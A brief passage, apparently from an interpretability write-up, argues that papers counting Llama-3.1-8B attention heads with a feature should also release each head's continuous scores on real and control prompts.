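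Counting the heads that have a feature requires a definition of having it, so continuous scores can't replace categories entirely. But readers can't recover from a count the individual scores, which they could use to rank or count the heads themselves. For Llama-3.1-8B, a file with each head's scores on the real and control prompts would contain only 2,048 numbers.
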